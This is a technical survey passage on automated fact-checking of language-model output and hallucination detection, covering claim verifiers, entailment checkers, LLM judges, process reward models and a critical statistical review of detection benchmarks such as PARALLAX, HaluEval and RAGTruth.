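Even the best systems here accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. A strong language model working from memory beat every earlier pipeline on macro-F1. These results call for some caution because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims whose wording resembled a claim in the human list, and FActScore and FIRE split the text so differently that most of their claims probably had no match. On the second benchmark, which used the kind of labels EAVer was trained on, Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of unsupported claims and EAVer accepted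 42%.

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting sentences into claims causes errors. For example, "Critics called the film a failure" can become "The film was a failure", which loses the attribution. Their method keeps each sentence whole unless it links many entities in a long chain or contains several unconnected facts. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks, was 65% to 70%, depending on the underlying model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported items a checker accepts and the share of unsupported items it rejects, so accepting everything scores 50%. VeriScore scored 58% to 65%, and SAFE, which they ran with only one small model, scored 54%.

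The evidence that splitting is to blame is weaker than these averages suggest. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third method all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore had almost the same balanced accuracy (74%) at separating supported sentences from the rest. ElementCheck did better than VeriScore (57% against 52%) when both also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence.

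SAFE agreed with people on 84% of claims in one study but was close to chance in another. The studies used different data and underlying models, but the difference in results is probably also partly due to the measure used. One stripped-down version of ElementCheck gave the right verdict on 79% of sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. About 80% of the sentences in that test were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have been right slightly more often.

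Long research reports written by AI agents are even harder to check. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a verifier for these reports that was 83.4% accurate, compared with 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker.

### Small models trained to test entailment

The fourth step of the pipeline, judging whether evidence supports a claim, does not require a large model. The step tests for entailment: a document entails a claim if anyone who accepts the document must also accept the claim. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained the MiniCheck models for this single task on synthetic pairs of documents and claims. The model reads a document and a claim together and outputs the probability that the document supports the claim. It needs only enough knowledge of the world to understand the text, so it is well suited to detecting faithfulness errors.

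*Verify with Caution* (2025) describes checkers that can read only about 500 tokens of a document at a time, so longer documents have to be cut into chunks. A claim whose support is spread over two distant paragraphs may then look unsupported in every chunk. Later checkers add other abilities. For example, *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a small model to write a few lines of reasoning before it answers yes or no.

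The main shared benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims paired with documents and ranks checkers by average balanced accuracy. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports an average of 79.5%, level with the best earlier results on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. It combines the verdicts of component "readers". The two it reports separately average 77.8% and 77.3%, so combining verdicts adds only about two points. Its lowest score on a single dataset is 60%, for answers to experts' questions, and its highest is 91%, for reasoning steps.

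Small checkers have performed well against much larger models. MiniCheck's scores in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) average 85.8 over the same 11 datasets, compared with 83.7 for GPT-4o, 84.4 for o1 and 87.0 for o3-mini. These larger models are now old, and the scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

As with any detector, precision is much lower when most claims are supported. If a checker correctly classifies 79.5% of supported claims and the same share of unsupported ones, and 10% of all claims are unsupported, only about 30% of its flags are correct.

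Specialist text is also difficult for these modules. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck correctly classified 72% of synthetic claims about financial documents. Training on similar financial data raised its accuracy to 87%, but accuracy rose less on two other financial benchmarks, from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63%.

### Missing and misleading evidence

Even an accurate entailment checker can give the wrong verdict if it is given the wrong document. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the documents that systems had retrieved with the ones human annotators had chosen, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

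Retrieval often fails to find the relevant evidence. On a collection of biomedical claims, the best system found 73% of the relevant documents within its first five results. On climate claims from social media, where people phrase things differently from scientists, no method found more than 12%. For the climate claims, giving a language model the retrieved articles made its verdicts less accurate than giving it the claim alone. A classifier that saw no evidence was right 62% of the time, ahead of two leading entries from a fact-checking competition. Usmanova and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims.

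More evidence is not always better. With ten search snippets per sentence, the stripped-down version of ElementCheck caught 16% of unsupported sentences. With twenty snippets it caught 11%, and with passages from full web pages 9%. More loosely related text probably gives a language model more material that looks like support. A second, targeted search on the parts of the sentence that remained uncertain raised the share of unsupported sentences caught to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences accepted from 95% to 89%.

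The choice of source can also change the score more than any difference between models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored biographies with VeriScore using web search, then again using only each subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed.

Citations in an answer don't replace checking its claims against evidence. Min and colleagues found that 36% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported sentences had citations.

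### Language models as judges

A general language model can check claims against evidence without special training. Its instructions can cover any kind of claim, but different models make different kinds of mistakes. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a test in which models read a scientific claim and the abstract of a paper, then chose between "supports", "contradicts" and "not enough information". GPT-5.4 chose "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite tendency. The much older GPT-4 was the most balanced, with a recall of 81%, 86% and 74% on the three labels.

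A stricter judge is not necessarily worse, since a hospital might prefer GPT-5.4's errors and a search engine might prefer Claude's. A developer who switches to a newer judge may change the rate of false alarms without noticing, so it is worth measuring both error rates again after each update.

Instructions matter about as much as the choice of model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of long factual answers. Its agreement with the correct labels rose from 63% to 78% when the researchers changed only the prompt and how they parsed its replies. The better prompt included an instruction for GPT-4o to write its own answer first.

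*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports similar results for recent models. Five verifier designs using GPT-5.6 Sol had F1 scores from 0.52 to 0.96. With the best design, six models scored between 0.91 and 0.96. The cheapest, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.91 for a total of $7.80, while Sol cost $298. For a developer with a limited budget, improving the design seems a better investment than paying for the strongest model.

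### Whether a model can find its own errors

Some methods have the generator check its own output. The best known is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft where the answers contradict it. In the Ford example, one question would be "When was Harrison Ford born?" The model should answer without seeing the draft, because otherwise it may copy the date it already wrote.

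Checking a draft by asking the model separate questions about its claims can only work if the model is more accurate about a fact when asked directly than when writing a paragraph. That is plausible for details it produced in passing. But if the model has learned the wrong date, its answer will match the draft, so separate questions would probably miss most of the errors that a model repeats in every sample.

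Asking a model directly whether its claims are true works poorly, as Obeso and colleagues found with long answers. In a *FActScore* experiment without retrieval, ChatGPT judged claims from biographies it had written. It accepted 90% of them, although people found support for only 58%. It must therefore have accepted at least about three quarters of the unsupported claims, though a few of those may have been true but missing from Wikipedia. When ChatGPT also received Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65% of the claims.

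ChatGPT was just as lenient with InstructGPT's claims, accepting 82% of them when only 42% had support. The problem may therefore be a tendency to accept anything plausible, combined with knowledge gaps that the two models share, more than a bias toward its own text. ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than current models, but Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted 42% to 69% of unsupported claims without search, which suggests that the weakness persists.

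*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a harder test, in which models had to rate accuracy on a fine-grained scale. Working from memory, the models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning and web search did not bring the scores to a good level, and curated evidence helped most.

Using a different model as the verifier removes only some of the shared errors. Checking claims against an outside source is more dependable, provided the generator did not also rely on that source. If a model copies an error from a web page and the verifier's search returns the same page, the verifier will find support for the error.

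### Verifiers for reasoning steps

In mathematics and programming, an answer can be wrong because of a faulty step instead of a false fact, and there may be no document to compare it with. Suppose a model has to work out how many pens are usable if a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and 5 pens are broken:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens in total.
2. 96 − 5 = 81 usable pens.
3. The answer is 81.

*ScalePRM* (2025) distinguishes verifiers by what they output. An outcome reward model scores whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model scores each step. One common form of process reward model is a language model with a small classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of each step, much like a probe. For a three-step solution, it might give the steps probabilities of being correct of 0.98, 0.07 and 0.10. To score the whole solution, a system can take the lowest value (0.07) or multiply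 them (about 0.007). Multiplying penalizes long solutions, because many slightly uncertain steps give a low product.

A generative verifier writes out its check before each verdict. For the second step, it might write that 96 − 5 is 91, not 81, and then mark the step as incorrect. This takes more computation, but a person can read the check, and developers can describe in words what should count as an error. According to *Hard2Verify* (2025), the field shifted toward generative verifiers partly because process reward models had given only limited gains over outcome models when used to train other models.

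The instructions have to specify how to score the steps after an error. In *PRISM* (2026), the verifier gives each step +1, 0 or −1, and a step that depends on a wrong one also gets −1. The pen solution would score +1, −1, −1. Other tests require finding only the first wrong step, so they don't need a rule for later ones.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes two mistakes that generative verifiers make. They may reject a step in a correct solution, or they may detect that a solution is wrong but misidentify the step where it first goes wrong. ProcessBench, a common mathematics benchmark, measures both with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy at finding the exact first error in wrong solutions and its accuracy at accepting correct ones. A verifier that finds the first error in 60% of wrong solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones gets an F1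 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. A verifier that rejected every solution would get an F1 of zero because it would accept no correct ones.

The clearest benefit comes from generating several solutions and letting a verifier choose one. The figures in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) are:

| Benchmark | Single solution | Solution chosen by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 71.5% | 90.0% |
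| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repairs) | 23.5% | 33.0% |

The same verifier also raised success rates on multi-step agent tasks by choosing among possible actions at each step, and the gain grew with the number of options.

These are large improvements, but they don't measure how well a verifier finds wrong steps. The verifier can affect the result only on problems where some sampled solutions are right and others wrong, and there it only has to rank a correct one first. It gets full credit even if it chooses a solution in which two errors cancel out. *SAPO* (2026) makes the same objection to judging process verifiers by final answers, and tests them on individual steps instead. But GPT-4o labeled those steps, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4o.

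Some benchmarks have a language model insert a mistake into a correct solution. *Hard2Verify* points out that these mistakes may not resemble the ones models make naturally. A verifier could learn to detect steps whose style differs from the surrounding text, then miss errors in a solution that a model wrote fluently from start to finish. When a problem has an exact formal statement, using a proof checker or running a program avoids most of these difficulties.

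### What agreement with labels means

Almost every accuracy figure in this section measures agreement with labels, and people do not fully agree on the labels. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. The two labelers agreed on 78%, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two people agreed on 88% of 109 claims from biographies, and the language model that supplied the labels matched human judgments on 76%.

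Some of this agreement is luck. Researchers often correct for that with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The two people in Amatya and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.50, which is only moderate, and those in *Truth in Contrast* had 0.73.

An overall figure also doesn't show which verdicts to trust. On claims where both of their annotators agreed, Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with VeriScore wrongly accepting half of the unsupported claims. The two studies used different texts, underlying models and labels, and Amatya and colleagues probably removed many of the hard cases by leaving out claims on which the annotators disagreed.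 A developer can't assume that a verifier will err in the same direction in a different setting.

Human labels have biases too. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied benchmarks in which people gave each summary a single label. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but people seem to pass summaries that are mostly right. They looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful even though five language models all flagged the same sentence. The share of such cases ranged from 2% to 40% across four benchmarks. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. A strict verifier would have lost points for catching them. Two of the four benchmarks come from LLM-AggreFact, so the same problem may be lowering the best scores on it.

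Experts are more accurate when they review disputed labels than when they label everything once. *DeepFact* reports that their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds of such reviews, which were also used to correct the benchmark. However, the reviews take expert time, and each correction changes the labels that systems are tested against.

Even perfect labels for support would not measure other qualities that users care about, such as relevance and completeness. VeriScore gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question, and Amatya and colleagues found such claims in about two fifths of the long biographies. Support labels also don't capture omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose facts are almost all correct. It says that she was excluded from the line of succession but never explains how she was restored to it and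 became queen.

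## Audits of detection benchmarks

A detector can score well on a popular benchmark without detecting hallucinations. This usually happens because the false answers differ from the true ones in style or length, or because the labels are wrong in a way that favors the detector. In *PARALLAX*, a large audit, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) conclude that most published detectors perform near chance on benchmarks without these flaws. Their warning about benchmark design seems right, but their own tests have serious problems, and the near-chance scores are weak evidence that the detectors don't work.

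### How a benchmark can measure the wrong thing

*HaluEval* is one of the most widely used benchmarks. For its question-answering part, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA. They gave ChatGPT each question, its right answer and a supporting text, and asked for a plausible false answer. The prompt allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each question and then picked the more plausible.

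The benchmark's true and false answers have different authors. For a question about which city two skyscrapers are in, the right answer is New York City, while the false answer is a full sentence that places both buildings in Albany. A detector could do well on pairs like this by flagging full sentences. A probe can learn the same shortcut, because a language model's hidden states reflect the length and style of the answers it processes. The shortcut would be useless in a chatbot, where one model writes both right and wrong answers in much the same style.

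This problem can affect any test in which the model reads answers that someone else wrote. It is less of a concern when the model writes the answers itself and people or a program label them afterwards.

### The PARALLAX audit

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods using six datasets and 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, but used only four methods and two datasets for the other 11 models.

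The audit classes four of the datasets as having supplied answers: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases. It classes the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as having generated answers.

Their main control is a text-similarity score. It represents each answer as a list of word counts, u or v, with more weight on rare words, and computes

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

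for the false answer and the correct one. The score uses no hidden states, yet it had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. A probe that scores about as well on the same data has not shown that it reads anything beyond the wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any method that does not beat this control by at least 0.05.

They also built a probe of their own, which they named DRIFT. It is unrelated to the DRIFT of Bhatnagar and colleagues, which reads a single middle layer. The PARALLAX probe averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. For each of the six pairs of layers a and b, it computes

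[h_b − h_a, cos(h_a, h_b), ‖h_b − h_a‖]

and applies logistic regression to all the results, which are 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B. Using the hidden states themselves instead of their differences worked equally well. That is unsurprising, since a linear probe can subtract one layer from another by itself.

The table gives AUCs for some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
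|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (control) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.77 | – |
| Layer-difference probe (PARALLAX's DRIFT) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Probe on variance across ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

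Hussain and Kantarcioglu draw three main conclusions:

- High scores on HaluEval come mostly from the supplied answers. When they had the model generate its own answers to HaluEval questions, the AUC of their probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62.
- Supervised probes work on HaluBench. SAPLMA and the layer-difference probe both reached 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, while methods that need no labels did much worse.
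- Nothing works on RAGTruth, where they report that every method had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.57.

### Problems with the audit

The text-similarity control uses the correct answer, which a detector would not have in practice. Its score of 0.98 shows that the true and false answers in HaluEval differ in wording, but a detector that processes one answer at a time may not be able to use that difference. Most of the 22 methods, including SAPLMA, scored near chance on HaluEval, so they did not benefit from any shortcut. It is also unclear how the control ranks answers, because the printed formula gives one number per pair. A classifier given only the answer being tested would be a fairer control.

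Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe prompts that contain both the correct and the false answer. In Li and colleagues' test, the model saw only one of the two, chosen at random. The most extreme form of the shortcut may therefore occur in PARALLAX's set-up but not in earlier studies that used HaluEval.

Classing HaluBench as generated text is mostly wrong. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *Lynx*, along with a verifier also called Lynx. For four of its six sources, they took correct answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o subtly change half of them to make them false. About 10,000 of the benchmark's 15,000 items come from HaluEval. Only 900, taken from RAGTruth, are ordinary model responses. A random sample of 500 would contain about 335 items from HaluEval and 30 from RAGTruth.

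PARALLAX's results also suggest that HaluBench contains the usual clues. The text-similarity control scored 0.77 on it, although a diagram in the paper shows about 0.50. The best score on HaluBench, 0.97, came from a method that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as requiring supplied answers. Supervised probes scored 0.91, which is well above the control and may reflect some real detection. But like SAPLMA's original result, that score comes from supplied text, so it is only weak evidence of whether a probe can detect a model's own mistakes.

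*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models, and these do contain natural errors. However, none of the six models is among the 12 in PARALLAX. Llama-3.3-70B was tested as an observer, reading text that other models had written.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table lists 0.78 for the probe on variance across samples and 0.39 for another supervised probe. They do not explain the 0.78, which would be clearly above chance.

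The samples were also small. Five of the six datasets had about 500 items, of which 80% were for training. For a detector with no signal at all, the standard error of the AUC is

SE = √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

where m and n are the numbers of hallucinated and correct test items. The RAGTruth sample has 153 items in one class and 347 in the other, so a 20% test set has about 31 and 69. The standard error is then 0.063, and a useless detector would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. A detector with a true AUC of 0.60 could easily look useless. The audit's confidence intervals are narrower than this and would fit a test on all 500 items, perhaps by cross-validation, but even then the range for a useless detector is about 0.44 to 0.56.

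Other studies have detected errors in RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the corpus, and the resulting verifier caught 81% of the responses that contained a hallucination, with 77% precision. Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probes averaged an AUC of 0.86 within single generators. These detectors may have succeeded partly by recognizing the type of task, since error rates differ greatly between the corpus's three tasks. Still, a lack of training data is a plausible reason for PARALLAX's poor results. PARALLAX used about 400 responses to fit a probe with 49,164 inputs, while the standard training set, according to *LUMINA* (2025), has 15,090 responses.

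A near-chance score for a published method can also mean that the new implementation is faulty. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reimplemented several of the methods and simplified some of them. Their version of SAPLMA uses logistic regression, while Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network. INSIDE is more worrying because it measures how much ten sampled answers differ, but the notes on reproducibility give a temperature of zero for all generation. At that setting, a model picks its most probable token every time, so the ten answers would be nearly identical. INSIDE's AUC was 0.50 on four of the six datasets, as one would expect if there were no differences to measure. Elsewhere the paper describes the samples as random, so it is unclear how they were generated.

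The paper gives three AUCs (0.96, 0.91 and 0.64) for the layer-difference probe on HaluEval with supplied answers. If 0.64 is correct, the AUC falls by only 0.02, to 0.62, with generated answers. The best support for the audit's main warning is the small check by Lee and colleagues, in which a direction learned from supplied answers failed on a model's own answers.

### Labels from word overlap

Generated answers avoid the problem of different authors, but someone or something has to label them. Many studies use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, then computes

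F = 2L / (a + r)

where L is the length of that sequence, a is the length of the answer and r is the length of the reference. A common rule is to label the answer as a hallucination if F is below 0.3.

If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", then F = 2 × 1 / (6 + 1) = 0.29, and the rule labels the correct answer a hallucination. If the reference is "July 13, 1942" and the model answers "July 14, 1943", then F = 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33, and the rule labels the wrong date correct.

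*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares these labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgements of whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The tests covered two models, three question sets and six detectors that need no labelled training data. The table gives AUCs for three of the detectors, averaged over the question sets. Perplexity measures output confidence using the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

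| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore scored highest of the three on both models with word-overlap labels, but semantic entropy scored highest on both with the judge's labels. The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's headline figure of 45.9% divides this fall by the lower score; relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. On Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher on average with the judge's labels, so the title's "illusion" applies to some detectors and models much more than to others.

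The judge's labels are more accurate than those from word overlap, but many are still wrong. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels, compared with 40% of those from word overlap. The answers were chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so both methods are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

### Answer length as a detector

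*The Illusion of Progress* also tests answer length as a detector, on the theory that wrong answers tend to be longer. With the judge's labels, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.73 for the length of a single answer, 0.68 to 0.75 for the average length of ten sampled answers, 0.69 to 0.76 for EigenScore, and 0.70 to 0.85 for semantic entropy. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may have measured little besides length. Part of the length effect could come from the labels, which count refusals as hallucinations, because a refusal with an explanation is often longer than a one-word answer.

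Word-overlap labels exaggerate the effect because they penalize long answers directly. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. With four repetitions, the AUC on Natural Questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) report weaker results for length as a detector in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They tested eight detectors with seven ways of labelling answers, on four models and four datasets. Length did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when they came from a language model acting as judge. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because an AUC of 0.7 can be the worst in one comparison and competitive in another. Length is trivial to compute, so any new detector should at least beat it.

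### How wrong labels change the AUC

Random label errors make every detector look worse. Suppose a share α of the items labelled as hallucinations are really correct, and a share β of the items labelled as correct are really hallucinations. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With α = β = 10%, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.82, and a true gain of 0.03 would be measured as 0.024. Santilli and colleagues show that errors of this kind do not systematically favor one detector over another, but they do make small differences harder to see.

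Random labeling errors are unlikely to explain PARALLAX's results on RAGTruth. Two annotators labeled the responses independently and agreed on 91.8% of them, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. Labels of that quality would lower a good detector's AUC somewhat, but not to 0.5.

Errors that the labels and the detector share can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a model gives 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and half of each are long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUC of 0.50. If the labelling method marks every long answer as wrong, including the 250 that are right, the "wrong" group has 750 answers, 500 of them long, and the "right" group has 250, all short. The same detector then has an AUC of 0.83.

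Switching to a language model as judge removes most of the length bias but can introduce other shared errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that detectors based on language models look better than they are when a language model also made the test labels. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. The 2026 paper also found that wrong training labels hurt fine-tuned detectors more than detectors that learn from a few examples in the prompt.

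### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to detect a model's hallucinations should include most of the following controls:

- The test uses answers that the model wrote itself, without seeing the correct answer. If another model wrote them, the study says so, because the result then applies to observers.
- The detector beats simple classifiers that read only the visible text, such as answer length, the words of the answer, and the words of the question. These classifiers get the correct answer only if the detector does too.
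- People check a random sample of the labels, and the study reports the error rate separately for items labelled correct and hallucinated. The labels do not come from the same model as the detector.
- All answers to the same question are on the same side of the split between training and test data. The researchers choose the layer and threshold without using the test data.
- The study reports how many hallucinated and correct items are in the test set, with a confidence interval. Near chance, an interval of ±0.05 requires about 250 of each.
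- Each older method first reproduces one of its published results. Otherwise, a low score on new data could be due to a faulty implementation.
- The study reports results for different kinds of questions as well as the average. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) groups questions by how often the names in the question and answer occur together. Every detector did worse as this association grew stronger, and most were barely above chance in the strongest group.

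## Tests on new tasks, datasets and languages

A detector that passes every control on one dataset can still fail on another. Published AUCs in transfer tests, which use a task, dataset or language absent from the training data, range from below 0.5 to 0.99. Detectors usually keep much of their accuracy when the new data are also short factual questions, but they often lose nearly all of it when the task changes or the errors have a different cause. Flaws in the tests partly explain some of the highest and lowest figures.

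### A score that comes from the mix of tasks

The best-known kind of failure is easiest to see in ReDeEP, a detector of faithfulness errors that combines two signals from inside the model. The first is how strongly the parts of the attention mechanism that tend to copy earlier text draw on the supplied document. The second is how much the small network in each layer changes the model's prediction, which its designers treat as a sign that the model is relying on its own memory. A response gets a high hallucination score when those attention parts draw little on the document and the small networks change the prediction a lot.

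*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) breaks down ReDeEP's results on RAGTruth by task. RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions from passages, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). In one data-to-text example, the data give a restaurant's WiFi as "no", but the model's description says the restaurant has free WiFi.

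The table gives AUCs for LLaMA-2 7B. The "task rule" flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. The counts of hallucinated responses are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Task | Responses with a hallucination | ReDeEP | Task rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 of 150 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Question answering | 52 of 150 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Summarization | 51 of 150 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
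| All three together | 226 of 450 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP's overall AUC is higher than its AUC on any single task, and a rule that never looks at the response does almost as well. This is possible because the AUC compares a random hallucination with a random correct response, and the two usually come from different tasks. There are 226 × 224 = 50,624 such pairs:

- In 47.9% of pairs, the hallucination is a data-to-text response and the correct response comes from another task. The rule ranks all of these correctly.
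- In 5.5%, it is the other way round, and the rule ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 46.6%, the rule gives both responses the same score, which counts as half.

The rule's AUC is therefore 0.479 + 0.466/2 = 0.712. The same arithmetic implies that ReDeEP correctly ranks about 80% of pairs from different tasks but only 55% of pairs from the same task. ReDeEP would therefore be almost no help to someone deciding which of 150 restaurant descriptions to distrust.

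With only 27 correct responses in the data-to-text task, a detector that guesses at random would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests, so ReDeEP's 0.40 doesn't show that its scores are reversed. On LLaMA-2 13B and LLaMA-3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.67 and 0.51 on this task. Its overall AUC (0.82 and 0.75) was again higher than its AUC on any single task.

Other detectors have the same problem. On LLaMA-2 7B, a semantic entropy probe had an overall AUC of 0.71 and SAPLMA 0.70, no better than the task rule. A probe can easily learn the rule, because data-to-text prompts contain data in a distinctive format. A logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on the model's last layer recognized that format without error.

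### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

If a probe has learned to recognize tasks, it should fail on a dataset with only one task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger model, LLaMA-3 70B, labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

A linear probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.51 on SQuAD with LLaMA-2 7B and 0.50 with LLaMA-3 8B. Linear probes trained and tested on SQuAD reached 0.69 and 0.70, so the hidden states contained a usable signal. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth had AUCs of 0.45 and 0.54. The paper concludes that none of the methods does better than chance outside its training data.

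That conclusion is probably too strong, because the linear probe's AUCs appear to come from its yes/no predictions, not its scores. They match the average recall of the two classes in nearly every row, and other classifiers in the same tables have an AUC of exactly 0.5 whenever they flag everything. A probe that ranked all SQuAD answers perfectly but scored every one above 0.5 would flag them all, and an AUC computed from those predictions would be 0.5. The RAGTruth probe's low F1 score (0.33) suggests that it put most SQuAD answers in one class. Some of its failure may therefore come from a threshold that needed recalibrating.

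Still, the ranking was probably poor too. SAPLMA's AUCs do not show this pattern, and SAPLMA scored only 0.55 in the same test with LLaMA-2 7B.

ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD, but this is weak evidence about transfer because it did no better with settings tuned on SQuAD. A third dataset, Dolly, gives clearer evidence. With LLaMA-3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on Dolly with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

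Observer probes trained on the same RAGTruth data transferred much better in one case. Rathmayr and colleagues tested theirs on HaluEval without further training and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summarization. The poor result on summarization is surprising, since RAGTruth contains summaries and no dialogue.

Three of the four observers scored higher on HaluEval's question answering than on RAGTruth itself, but answer length may have inflated the results. HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer, so a probe that had learned to flag long answers would do well there.

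### Short factual questions

Probes transfer more reliably when the question format stays the same. The mildest shift is a change of prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors on questions that a model knows how to answer. They asked each question six times and kept those that the model always got right, about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA. They then used new prompts, including requests for accuracy, imitations of a hesitant user, and a story with typos about two students who only need to pass a test.

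The models then gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after being instructed to be truthful.

A linear probe trained on errors from one style of prompt was tested on a second style, where it performed within 5% of a probe trained on the second style. Of the questions that a model got wrong under at least one of two styles, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both, so the probe must have learned more than a list of hard questions. However, the model, dataset and answer format stayed the same, so this is weak evidence about how the probe would do on a new task.

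In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) also changed the dataset, training probes only on TriviaQA and testing them on questions from HaluEval and on PopQA, whose questions cover obscure people and things. The models wrote their own answers, which avoids the problem with HaluEval's supplied answers.

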